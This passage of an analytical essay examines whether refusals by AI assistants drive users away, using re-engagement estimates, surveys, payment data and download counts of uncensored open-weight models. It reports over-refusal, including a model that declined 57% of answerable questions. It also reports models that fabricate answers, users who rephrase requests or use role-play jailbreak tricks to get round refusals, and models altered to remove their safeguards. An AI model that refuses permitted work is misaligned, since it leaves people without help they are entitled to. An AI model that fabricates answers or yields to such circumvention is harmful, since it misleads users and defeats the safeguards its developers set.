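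Two of the *Encanto* conversations show the calculation. One user was refused, and had a predicted chance of 0.293 of writing again if the model had answered. The user left, so the conversation contributes 0 − 0.293 = −0.293. The other user got the episode and had a predicted chance of 0.371, but also left, so the prediction was too high by 0.371. The method multiplies this error by the odds that the model would refuse such a prompt, 0.497/0.503 or about 0.99, and adds the result, 0.367. Together the two conversations contribute about +0.07. Because both users left, the pair of conversations gives no sign that the refusal drove anyone away. Adding up the contributions of all 36,410 conversations in this group and dividing by its 5,943 refusals gives a loss of 13.4 percentage points in the chance of writing again.

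Kireyev obtained 13 estimates precise enough to use. The 2023 demo in the table was a public website where people could try various models. The other conversations come from a free chatbot that offered OpenAI's models, and are either a sample of general traffic or a sample with additional risky prompts. All the estimates cover only prompts that a moderation program scored as at least slightly risky.

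| Model | Conversations | Change in re-engagement, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Extra risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | Extra risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | 2023 demo | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | Extra risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | General | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | 2023 demo | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
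| GPT-4o-mini | Extra risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | 2023 demo | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o | Extra risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | General | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Extra risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b | 2023 demo | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Extra risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

Refusals clearly reduced re-engagement in seven of the thirteen cases, by 2.9 to 17.4 points. The other six cases showed no statistically clear effect. Among these, the interval for GPT-4.1-mini is narrow enough to exclude a loss of even one point, but a loss of 11 points remains possible for GPT-4o-mini on the risky sample.

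Users of Koala-13b who met a refusal were 21 points less likely to write again than those who didn't, but adjusting for prompts reduces the gap to about 3 points, which can't be told apart from zero. Most of the raw gap arose because people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue anyway. A company that looked only at its raw logs could easily conclude that its refusals were driving users away when they had very little effect.

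Refusals by the same version of GPT-4o led to a drop of 7.6 points among general users and 2.9 points in the sample with extra risky prompts. People who often test an assistant's limits may be less surprised when it refuses. The intervals overlap, so part of this difference could be due to chance, but Kireyev reasonably concludes that each company would have to measure the effect among its own users.

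The loss shrinks across the three dated versions of GPT-4, and GPT-4.1-mini, the newest model in the data, shows practically none. This could be a trend over time, perhaps because people got used to refusals, but the intervals for the GPT-4 versions overlap too, and the users changed along with the models.

GPT-3.5-turbo is the exception, with a positive estimate. Kireyev had a language model sort the messages that followed a refusal, and 78% of those containing any text either repeated the request or tried to get round the refusal. Many other messages were empty, which made the model try again and often produce what it had just refused. Across all 13 samples, 58% of the messages with text repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% used tricks such as asking the model to play a character without rules.

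Re-engagement is therefore a poor measure of satisfaction, and the negative estimates probably understate how much people dislike refusals. It is a less misleading measure of competition, because a user who is still arguing with an assistant has not yet taken the request to a rival.

The style of a refusal affected users' behaviour here, as it affected ratings in the experiments. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals reduced re-engagement by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6.

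A hidden difference between the matched prompts would overturn the six firmest of the 13 results only if it more than tripled the odds of a refusal. When Kireyev used a second program to identify refusals, the losses for all three GPT-4 versions remained, but the loss for Vicuna-13b was no longer statistically significant, so the count of seven is approximate.

The method also works badly for the most cautious models. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, which left too few answered ones for comparison. Its estimated loss of 24.5 points was large but too imprecise to include. A conservative AI should abstain every time the same unclear option comes up, and the more consistently it does so, the less researchers can learn about its users from this kind of natural experiment.

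### From a lost message to a lost customer

The effect of refusals on a whole service depends on how often they happen. Suppose 1% of conversations include a refusal and each refusal reduces re-engagement by 7.6 percentage points, the figure for GPT-4o's general users. Re-engagement across all conversations then falls by 0.01 × 7.6 = 0.076 percentage points, or 76 in every 100,000 conversations.

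The real sample gives a somewhat higher figure. GPT-4o refused risky opening requests in 540 of its 14,848 general conversations, or 3.6%. If each refusal raised the chance of losing the conversation by 7.6 percentage points, about 41 conversations were lost, or 0.28% of the total. The share is likely to be larger for a service whose customers mostly send risky prompts, as might be true of an adult role-play app. In the risky sample for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, the model refused 16.3% of requests and each refusal raised the chance of loss by 13.4 points, so about 2.2% of conversations were lost. Developers can reduce these losses by targeting refusals better.

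"Lost" here means only that someone who would otherwise have sent another message didn't. This differs from churn, the share of customers who stop using or paying for a service in a given period. Someone may give up on one conversation and start another an hour later, or argue with the assistant for ten minutes and then cancel the subscription.

A small calculation shows how much this distinction matters. If a user has 30 conversations a month, each with a 1% chance of a refusal, the chance of at least one refusal in a month is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. If 4% of the users who are refused then leave for a permissive rival, the service loses about 1% of its users each month. At that rate, the cautious service in the earlier model fell from half the market to 27% in five years when nobody returned. But if only one in a thousand leaves, the monthly loss is under 0.03%, and almost any difference in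 price or quality would matter more. Kireyev's data are compatible with either departure rate.

Other evidence on this point is limited. Kireyev cites a study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term abandonments followed a single failed exchange, and 90% followed three or fewer. This suggests that a few bad replies may be enough to drive users away, at least when they are bank customers who can call a human instead. But the failures were not refusals, and these figures don't show that they caused customers to leave. Surveys that ask people why they switched assistants provide more direct evidence about churn.

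The conversations are also old for this field, dating from 2023 to the middle of 2025. The assistants of late 2026 are far more capable, so a user who leaves over a refusal may be giving up much more. Both websites served researchers, and their users included many enthusiasts and testers. These users paid nothing and had no subscription to cancel, so they might be quicker to leave than ordinary customers. But those who came to find out what the model would refuse might mind refusals less.

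### How often leading models guess

The leading models of autumn 2026 do not fit very well with the prediction that competition will push every assistant toward guessing if customers prefer a fabricated answer to "I don't know". Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model that can't answer a factual question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of declining. It reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

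On 100 questions it could not answer correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra would give 59 wrong answers, while Gemini 4 Argon would give four and decline the rest. Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra took the top two places in the firm's overall ranking, so a model could rank near the top with either a high or a low guessing rate. The rates also do not simply follow developers' reputations for caution, since Anthropic's model guessed far more often than Google's.

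A low guessing rate is not always good. Nahar and colleagues mention an earlier test in which a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 fabricated least often when it answered, but refused about 57% of answerable questions. A model like that would annoy users for little benefit. Artificial Analysis also used different settings across models, running GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort.

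These differences are much too small to account for a range from 4% to 59%, and the market has evidently not settled on one level of factual abstention. Users may hardly notice the guessing rate when they choose an assistant, since a fabricated answer looks like any other until somebody checks it. Customers may also want different things. A law firm that has to answer for an invented court case has good reason to pay for a model that declines to guess, while someone settling a casual argument may be happy with a guess.

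## Why consumers choose an assistant and leave it

A subscriber sends hundreds of requests, most of which no assistant would refuse, and chooses between assistants by weighing the occasional refusal against price, speed, habit and the quality of all the other answers. Researchers have studied this choice through surveys, which ask people for their reasons, and through payment records, which cover far more people but show only what they paid for, not why.

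### Complaints about refusals

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of seven assistants in late 2025. It recruited mostly through Reddit forums on AI and productivity, and received 388 responses. Its comparisons between assistants use a second wave of 237 people, and many of the figures are based on far fewer. Almost 80% of the respondents used AI daily or nearly so, and software developers were the largest occupational group, so these people would have no trouble opening a second assistant.

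One question was about the most frustrating limitation of AI assistants. Of 170 answers, 38 (22.4%) were about invented facts and 26 (15.3%) about content filtering, such as over-refusals and blocked creative writing. The next most common complaint, with 17 answers, was forgetting what the user had said earlier. The complaints about filtering were disproportionately about ChatGPT and Claude. The counts are rough because Awan and colleagues sorted the answers themselves without an independent check. Users can also be frustrated with an assistant for years without leaving it.

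A developer could reduce the two most common complaints, refusals and invented facts, at the same time. Awan and colleagues treat them as a trade-off, in which tighter filters mean fewer invented facts and more refusals. That is true of an assistant that declines when it is unsure of its facts, but a content filter reacts to the subject of a request, so the same assistant can refuse to write a murder scene and later invent a court case.

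The survey also asked people to rate nine possible reasons for choosing each assistant, from 1 to 5. Content policy was the top reason for choosing Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, with an average of 3.69, higher than for any other assistant. Claude's users gave their highest ratings to its suitability for work (3.84) and the quality of its answers (3.80). Some people evidently pick an assistant because it is permissive. But the Grok average comes from only 26 people, and the true figure could easily be between about 3.2 and 4.2.

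Of the 237 respondents, 35 (14.8%) had used Grok in the previous six months and 59 (24.9%) had used Claude. Grok's users rated their satisfaction with it at 3.50 out of 5, while 45 Claude users rated theirs at 3.80, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Among respondents who had changed their main assistant, 21 had switched to Gemini, 14 to Claude, 12 to ChatGPT, eight to Mistral and six to Grok. Eleven of those who switched to Claude came from ChatGPT, as did five of those who switched to Grok. If refusals were driving many people away from ChatGPT, more of them would probably have gone to Grok than to Claude, which also draws complaints about refusals. The numbers are small, so this only hints that refusals were not a common reason for leaving ChatGPT.

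### Claude and Grok among American users

A larger survey with a more representative sample had similar results. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 and weighted the answers to match the age, education and, for some estimates, industries of AI users in the country. Zou works for the company Profound. The table shows the results of both surveys.

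| Measure | Claude | Grok | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in the past six months, late 2025 | 24.9% | 14.8% | Awan and colleagues |
| Average satisfaction, 1 to 5 | 3.80 | 3.50 | Awan and colleagues |
| Had heard of it, June 2026 | 79.4% | 68.5% | Zou |
| Used in the past month | 34.1% | 19.9% | Zou |
| Main assistant | 7.0% | 1.8% | Zou |
| Share of its users on a paid plan | 34% | 21% | Zou |

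About one in five of Claude's users made it their main assistant, compared with one in eleven of Grok's. Both were behind ChatGPT, the main assistant of 58% of users, and Gemini, with 25%. Grok's permissive reputation has not given it a large share of the market, but Claude's lead over Grok is not good evidence that people like caution. Much of Claude's strength is in programming, where most requests don't come close to breaking a content rule. Claude was the main assistant for 33% of users who code, compared with 39% for ChatGPT.

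Caution might also help an assistant by making people trust its developer. Of 592 people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59% put Claude higher. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76% of its users, but for 41% of people who knew of it and did not use it. Zou concludes that users come to trust Claude through experience. Part of the gap could have other causes, since people who already trust a company are more likely to try its product, and anyone Claude annoyed enough to quit would now be among the non-users.

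### What card payments show

The best evidence on paying consumers comes from Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*. They identified payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in anonymous credit and debit card records, which covered 174 million Americans and 114 billion transactions from January 2021 to April 2026. For the main analysis, they kept only months in which a consumer made at least 20 transactions, to capture people's main card (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*). That left 82 million consumers.

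In April 2026, 2.9% of these consumers paid for at least one of the four services. 2.4% paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic. Nearly all who paid had a basic plan that cost $30 a month or less.

Few subscribers stayed for long. Annual retention, the share of customers still paying after a year, ranged from 20% to 45% across the four providers. Faisal (2026), in *Harvard Study*, gives the paper's figures for people who subscribed for the first time, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费* (2026), adds the twelve-month figure for xAI:

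| Time since first payment | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 77% | about 65% | about 65% |
| 3 months | 65% | about 50% | about 50% |
| 6 months | 55% | about 40% | about 40% |
| 12 months | about 45% | about 30% | about 33% |

Google had the lowest retention. It was probably 20%, the bottom of the paper's range, although 凤凰网 reports 25%. Netflix and Spotify kept about 70% of their customers over a year in the same data.

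Anthropic and xAI lost paying customers at almost the same rate, even though Grok attracts people who dislike restrictions and Claude is a common target of complaints about them. If refusals were a main reason customers leave, xAI should have kept a clearly larger share of its customers than Anthropic did. OpenAI, which also drew those complaints, kept the largest share.

These numbers don't rule out a smaller effect. They imply that between the first month and the twelfth, Anthropic lost nearly 7% of its remaining subscribers each month, xAI about 6% and OpenAI about 5%. In the earlier model, a loss of just 1% a month was enough to make the cautious service shrink steadily. An extra 1% would be hard to notice in monthly churn of 5% to 7%, most of which may be people who tried a paid plan and went back to a free one.

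The average AI subscription lasts seven months, according to data from the bank PNC reported in CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. PNC took this as a sign that many users find lasting value, while Egan and colleagues consider retention low. But OpenAI's retention figures work out to a little over seven months of payments per new subscriber in the first year, so the bank and the economists may well be measuring the same behaviour in different ways.

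### New models and small price differences

Customers moved more often when a provider released a major new model. According to 凤凰网, when OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the share of users who switched to it from rivals or renewed rose by about 25% that month and 23% the next. If these are relative increases, they are modest. For example, a 25% increase would raise the share of rivals' customers who switch in a month from 2% to 2.5%. Faisal reports a much larger change for Anthropic, whose share of consumers tripled between January and April 2026 after the release of Claude 4.6.

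Price had a strong effect too. Press reports give the paper's estimate of the price elasticity of demand as about −4.6, which means that a 1% price rise reduces the number of paying customers by about 4.6%. The reports then multiply by ten and conclude that a 10% rise would drive away 46% of customers. This exaggerates the loss, because elasticities describe small changes. If the elasticity stays at −4.6 throughout, a 10% rise leaves 1.1^−4.6, or about 65%, of customers, a loss of about 35%. The reports also do not make clear whether the estimate applies when one provider raises its price or when all of them do. The difference matters a great deal, because customers can switch to a rival in the first case but only to a free plan in the second.

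Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying users of ChatGPT what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 43% said they would keep their plan, 22% would move to a cheaper one, 20% would switch to a competitor and the rest would give up AI tools. Other people's card spending shows an elasticity of −4.6, which implies that 36% would keep paying, so the survey answers agree fairly well with actual behavior.

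Such price sensitivity makes the alignment tax a practical problem for any developer that depends on consumers. Suppose a cautious developer raises its price from $20 to $21 a month to pay for more safety work, while rivals leave theirs unchanged. At an elasticity of −4.6, it would lose about a fifth of its paying customers. It would have to absorb the cost or find buyers less sensitive to price, such as businesses. Anthropic depends less on consumers than OpenAI does. Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumers supply about 20% of Anthropic's revenue and 60% of OpenAI's.

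Egan and colleagues also estimated how attached people are to particular providers. Somebody might pay for both ChatGPT and Claude because having one makes the other more useful, or because they like AI in general. Records of the same consumers over time can help separate these explanations, and a liking for AI in general turned out to matter much more than a liking for any one provider. 凤凰网 reports a correlation of 0.89 between people's taste for OpenAI's products and for Anthropic's. If many people strongly disliked the way Claude handles requests but not the way ChatGPT does, the correlation should be lower. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have fairly similar content rules, so comparing either with xAI would reveal more.

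Weak loyalty somewhat supports the competitiveness objection. Egan and colleagues find that consumers increasingly treat the services as substitutes, as the best models have become more alike. When two assistants are almost equally good, a minor annoyance may decide which one a person uses. Claude may have lost few users over its refusals while it was gaining users for other reasons, but it could lose more if every rival's answers were as good.

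### People who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude

*ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention*, by the market research firm YipitData, is the most direct comparison of two assistants by the same customers. It uses email receipts from an American panel to identify 2,439 people who were paying for both ChatGPT and Claude on December 31, 2025, and checks what they were paying for six months later.

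By June 30, 2026, 24.7% of the panelists who had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude (about 600 people) had kept only Claude, almost five times as many as the 5.0% (about 120) who had kept only ChatGPT. The other published figures imply that about 67% still paid for both and fewer than 3% paid for neither. ChatGPT kept 72.5% of these dual subscribers, compared with 80.4% of the 40,857 panelists who paid for ChatGPT but not for Claude.

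Some of these customers may have cancelled without leaving a receipt. YipitData counted a direct subscription as active for up to 400 days unless it saw a cancellation, so its retention figures are probably too high. This may partly explain why they are far above the 55% that OpenAI kept after six months in the card data. The card data also follows people from their first payment, when many leave quickly, whereas the YipitData panel included subscribers who had already stayed for years.

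These results fit poorly with a simple version of the claim that users leave cautious assistants for permissive ones. The dual subscribers had used both products and met whatever refusals Claude gave them, and when they gave one up, it was usually ChatGPT. Only a few months earlier, Awan and colleagues had recorded complaints about Claude's filtering. Such complaints can be sincere and common without making many people cancel, especially if the people who run into refusals also have the most use for the product.

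But all 2,439 had already decided that Claude was worth paying for. In many cases ChatGPT was probably the older subscription, since 72% of its users in Awan and colleagues' survey had started with it, compared with 29% of Claude's. These subscribers may already have been moving to Claude when they added it. Anyone who tried Claude in the autumn and gave up over a refused request was no longer in the group by December. ChatGPT is also hardly a permissive rival, since users make the same complaints about it. A panel of people who paid for both Claude and Grok would be a much better test.

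### Reasons that payment data cannot separate

The months covered by the panel were unusual for Anthropic. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* attributes a record rise in subscribers to new products, viral marketing and the company's clash with the Defense Department. Indagari, an analytics firm that tracks the card payments of about 28 million Americans, found that paid subscriptions to Claude more than doubled in early 2026. In June, The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) used Indagari's data to report growth of about 75% since January. These estimates differ from each other and from the tripling in Egan and colleagues' data, but all show large growth at a developer with a reputation for caution.

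Better capability is an obvious explanation for moving to Claude. The payment data don't distinguish a programmer who moved because Claude writes better code from someone who moved because they trusted its caution. The New Consumer's *Focus on AI* (2026) reports, from another set of card data, that Claude's customers spend far more per person than ChatGPT's. This suggests heavy use for work.

Price explains why people who paid $40 a month for ChatGPT and Claude would drop one, but it explains less about which one they kept, since both companies sell a popular plan at $20 a month. ChatGPT also has a free version, so someone who kept only the Claude subscription could still use ChatGPT every day, even though YipitData counts that person as having left it.

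Novelty brings in customers who may not stay. Claude was new to many Americans in early 2026, and in the card data about a third of Anthropic's new subscribers had left after a month. A count taken during a surge includes many of these customers.

Brand is the hardest factor to separate from caution. The steepest rise in new subscribers came in late January and February, during the coverage of Anthropic's standoff with the department. Some people may have subscribed because they admired the company for refusing the government. They would have been rewarding its caution about weapons and surveillance, which they would never encounter when asking the assistant for a recipe. A developer could have a restrictive assistant and a reputation for recklessness, or the reverse.

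Refusals could have been driving subscribers away throughout. If Claude lost 1% of its subscribers each month because of refusals and gained 3% because of better programming, the payment data would show total growth of 2%, and the loss would not be visible in that total.

An experiment could separate these influences. Zou showed each participant six pairs of imaginary subscriptions, which differed in monthly price and in how the provider handled conversations, and asked which they would take. Zou calculated from their choices that users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations. Zou did not test refusals, but the same method could estimate what users would pay to avoid them by describing one plan that declines one request in a hundred and another that declines none. The nearest equivalent outside experiments is a service that changes its content rules overnight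 while its model and price stay the same.

### Taking one request elsewhere

Users can get around a refusal by trying another assistant without leaving the first. In Awan and colleagues' survey, 82.4% of the 170 people who gave complete answers had used at least two assistants in the past six months, and 52.9% had used three or more. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) quotes Jonathan Gropper, a lawyer, who compares such users to a mechanic who owns several types of screwdriver.

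The share of ordinary users who use more than one assistant depends on the definition. Four in five of Zou's participants had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% had different main assistants for different kinds of task. Even the 43% figure can miss switching caused by refusals, because Zou asked about six broad categories, such as coding and creative work. A novelist who writes most scenes with Claude and takes only the violent ones to Grok has one main assistant for creative work, so she may not count as dividing her tasks.

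Payment data also miss her use of a second assistant if it is the free version of Grok. Suppose her usual assistant refuses one request in every 30. If she takes only that request to the second assistant, it answers about 3% of her requests. But since the second assistant is already open, she might make her next ten requests there before going back. It would then answer 11 of every 40, or more than a quarter. In both cases she pays only for her subscription to the first company, so reports of low churn are compatible with very different amounts of diverted work. The first company's chat logs have the same gap, since a user who spends five minutes with a rival looks the same in them as one who takes a break.

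Multi-homing can also make competition look fiercer than it is. Researchers at the University of Maryland's Smith School examined worldwide app-store data for seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. They found that major launches tended to coincide with growth for the whole category, with little sign that the leading assistants took users from each other. Egan and colleagues, by contrast, found more switching around launches. Both findings can be right, because people can add a free app without dropping the ones they have, while a second subscription costs another $20 a month.

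Paying for several services at once is still common but has become less so as their capabilities have come to overlap. This could make refusals matter either less or more to a cautious developer. A person with only one subscription may put up with a refusal or take the request to a free service. But if refusals are frequent enough to make that person switch, the developer loses the whole subscription rather than a few requests to a second service.

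The share of work diverted to a permissive AI is also a poor guide to that work's importance. A city government could use a cautious AI for permits, budget scheduling and complaints, and consult a permissive one only about replacing council elections with predicted votes. The cautious AI would keep nearly all of the city's work, but the city might still abolish the elections.

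## Demand for uncensored open-weight models

Some requests that assistants refuse go instead to open-weight models that people run for free on their own computers, so this use never appears in payment records. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered or trained so that it seldom refuses.

Downloads of uncensored models are better evidence of how refusals affect people's choices than subscriptions are, because Claude and Grok also differ in price, skill and reputation. An uncensored model and its original are both free and share nearly all their training, so they differ mainly in what they refuse. If most people preferred the permissive version, all else being equal, downloads of uncensored models should overtake downloads of the originals.

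### How many uncensored models there are

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed count of uncensored models. It covers Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, from January 2024 to early March 2026. 10a Labs found 12,360 relevant repositories, or pages that hold the files for a model or dataset. These included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. The rest were models made by blending several others, plus a few datasets.

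*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counted 8,608 repositories by September 2025. The NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, May 2026) puts the number at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024, but includes only models altered by one method.

All three totals are approximate. 10a Labs had an AI model sort 17,727 search results and did not check its accuracy against human judgment. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", so the total probably contains some models that were built for games and never had their refusals removed.

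*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million models by late 2025. The 12,360 repositories are about 0.6% of that total. Their share among language models must be higher, because the two million include models that generate images, recognise speech or sort text, few of which ever refused requests.

The tenfold growth since 2024 also looks less dramatic beside the growth of open models in general. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and found that their total downloads rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion a year later. Uncensored models could multiply quickly in a market growing that fast without becoming more popular relative to ordinary ones.

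### Why uploads are not users

Downloads measure demand better than uploads do, because uploading a model takes little effort and the model may go unused. Sokhansanj found 43.1 million downloads for all the uncensored repositories combined, though figures were missing for about a tenth of them. At the time, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single ordinary model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 38.4 million.

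Whole model families make a fairer comparison. In September 2025, the two largest, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, together had about 649 million downloads by Lambert and Brand's count. Uncensored models had about 7% as many. This figure is rough because Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from their older data and Sokhansanj did not. But it suggests that uncensored models have a noticeably larger share of downloads than of uploads, and that ordinary models are still far more popular.

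Download counts are also an unreliable measure of how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, so one person who runs a model on a new rented server every day can add hundreds of downloads a year. Software tests inflate the count further. Longpre and colleagues describe a popular program that automatically downloads an old, small model for its tests, although hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. The count can also be too low, because a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

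### Two altered models and their originals

Downloads of individual models vary enormously. The table compares two Qwen models with one altered version of each.

| Original | Downloads of the original | Downloads of the altered version | Altered as a share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.4 million a month | 13,540 in a month | 0.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 14.1 million, including an official compressed version | 2.39 to 3.06 million | 17% to 22% |

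The original Qwen3.5-27B had about 250 downloads for each download of the altered version. The original's download figure comes from *Qwen3.5-27B*, a listing by the software company Mixpeek, and the altered version's comes from its own page on Hugging Face.

This probably understates the demand for permissive versions of the model. Other accounts offer 12 compressed copies of the altered version, and people can also download it elsewhere. A second registry listed 135,700 downloads of altered Qwen3.5 models, but that total covers many sizes and more than one month.

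The altered Qwen3.6 model is a clear exception to the idea that uncensored models are a tiny niche. Hugging Face showed 3.06 million downloads for it at one point in 2026 and 2.39 million at another. More people had marked the model as a favourite when the download figure was lower, so the figure probably counts recent downloads rather than a lifetime total. Qwen's own page showed 6.45 million downloads for the original and 7.65 million for the compressed version. The altered model's lower figure is about 17% of those two combined, but the true share could be well below that because the counts come from different dates and other accounts also host copies of the original.

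Even in this case, the originals were several times as popular. If people who run their own models cared most about avoiding refusals, the altered version should have been ahead, since it costs no more and is just as easy to download. However, many downloads of the originals come from companies and automated systems, which may rarely send requests that the model would refuse. The gap could be much smaller among private individuals.

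### Why a few accounts produce most of the copies

Many people make uncensored models, but far fewer copy them in bulk. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that had published an original uncensored model, and 61% of them had published only one. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies.

The difference arises because someone who alters a model has to choose one and decide how it should behave. Compressing a finished model is routine, and an account that has automated it can do it for thousands of models. The largest copying account made 2,905 of the 8,164 copies. It takes requests from the public, and its request page has about 3,000 discussions. Another account had copied more than 26,000 models of all kinds, only about 6% of them uncensored. Its uncensored copies are almost no evidence of demand for permissiveness, because it copies nearly everything.

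Most copies are of popular originals. The average original had 2.4 copies, but one producer's 192 models had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. The remaining originals averaged fewer than two. Sokhansanj found that downloads were similarly concentrated, with 20 of 1,303 accounts receiving 85.8% of them.

Copies also make permissive models hard to withdraw. When a company changes the rules of a service such as ChatGPT, it changes them for every user. No company has that control over an open-weight model, because deleting the original leaves the copies in place. The second-largest copying account disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, but 10a Labs reports that copies of the account's models remain elsewhere. Permissive open-weight models can therefore stay available even when few people want them, whereas a cautious commercial assistant needs paying customers.

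### Why applications followed ease of installation

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a website where programmers publish code, and found 1,643 applications that use an uncensored model, recommend one or select one by default. General chatbots made up 37% of them, and security tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. The applications had received about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, or seven each on average. Most of them are probably small personal projects.

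New applications appeared at about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. This growth sped up in the middle of 2025, before the big increase in new uncensored models, which began in November, when altering a model became much easier. Producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month before then and about 338 a month afterwards. If the supply of models had driven the growth in applications, the increase in models should have come first.

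The earlier growth in applications coincided with improvements to a registry that lets a programmer install a model with one command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention this registry, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One model family powers 30% of the applications, mainly because the registry offers it by default. The producer whose 192 originals were copied so often supplies models for only 109 applications, or about 7%.

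Programmers therefore seem to have chosen from the uncensored models that were easy to install and ignored most of the others. The timing does not prove that easier installation caused the growth, because open models were also improving in 2025 and AI coding assistants were making all software quicker to write. Applications using ordinary models may have grown just as fast, but 10a Labs did not compare the two.

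Convenience matters for the competitiveness objection because it usually favours the cautious assistants. ChatGPT opens in a browser and doesn't need a powerful graphics card. A person annoyed by one refusal may not think it worth spending an evening installing software, but might switch if permissive models became as easy to use.

### Role-play on a model marketplace

Some people use open models without running them on their own computers. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of models from different developers and charges by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed 100 trillion tokens of its traffic in *State of AI*. They work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, so they have a commercial interest in the growth of this market.

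Open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. About 52% of their traffic was role-play, in which the model plays a character in a story or game, so role-play on open models made up roughly 17% of all OpenRouter traffic. Google's text classifier labelled 15.4% of role-play, on open and closed models together, as adult content. If the same proportion held for open models, adult role-play on them would be about 2.7% of OpenRouter's traffic.

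Closed models such as Claude and GPT handled about 70% of role-play tokens in May 2025, but their share had fallen to 42% by late in the year. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models attract role-players partly because content filters restrict them less. This fits what Kireyev and Vitorino found about risky prompts.

But hardly any of this traffic can have gone to uncensored models. When Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter in October 2025, only one of its 529 models was uncensored. The role-players mostly used ordinary open models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for which role-play and casual chat often made up more than two thirds of use. Some ordinary open models are already quite permissive. In Sokhansanj's tests, one unaltered DeepSeek model answered 39% of unsafe requests, about twice the average for unaltered models.

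Price is a serious rival explanation. Role-play uses a lot of text, which makes cheap models attractive, and Aubakirova and colleagues found that it was among the less expensive kinds of use per token. The classifier also covered only a small sample of prompts, from users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount and who may care more about price than other customers do. To separate price from permissiveness, a researcher could compare open models that cost the same but refuse at different rates.

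Token counts also overstate the number of people involved. Someone who spends an evening on fantasy role-play can use as many tokens as hundreds of people asking short factual questions. OpenRouter's customers are unusual, too. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use its data to measure adoption because its range of models and users is limited and its figures overrepresent models that are hard to access elsewhere.

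Some departures were also temporary. In several groups of DeepSeek users, the active share fell and then rose again a few months later, which Aubakirova and colleagues attribute to people trying other models and coming back. DeepSeek is relatively permissive, and similar data on a cautious model would help show whether it can recover the users it loses.

### Why people use uncensored models

Nobody has surveyed the users of uncensored models on a large scale, and developers cannot see what people ask a model running on a home computer. The available evidence comes from published applications, role-play traffic and interviews. It suggests several motives, with different consequences for a cautious AI.

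Sexual and violent fiction is probably one of the largest sources of demand for uncensored open-weight models. WYSU reports that several people on X said they used altered models to make pornography. Only 92 of the 1,643 GitHub applications were for sexual role-play or stories, but someone who wants a story has little reason to publish code, so GitHub is a poor place to look for such users. A conservative AI would have no reason of its own to refuse their requests, since people have written erotic and violent stories for thousands of years and another one is hardly novel. Assistants that refuse are applying a content policy.

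Security researchers have a practical reason to want models that don't refuse. To test a company's defences, they may need to write a convincing scam email or a program that exploits a flaw, and an ordinary assistant can't easily distinguish them from criminals. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without restrictions can help with such research and with catching offenders. 10a Labs counted 257 security tools among the applications, though some are for attacking systems rather than defending them.

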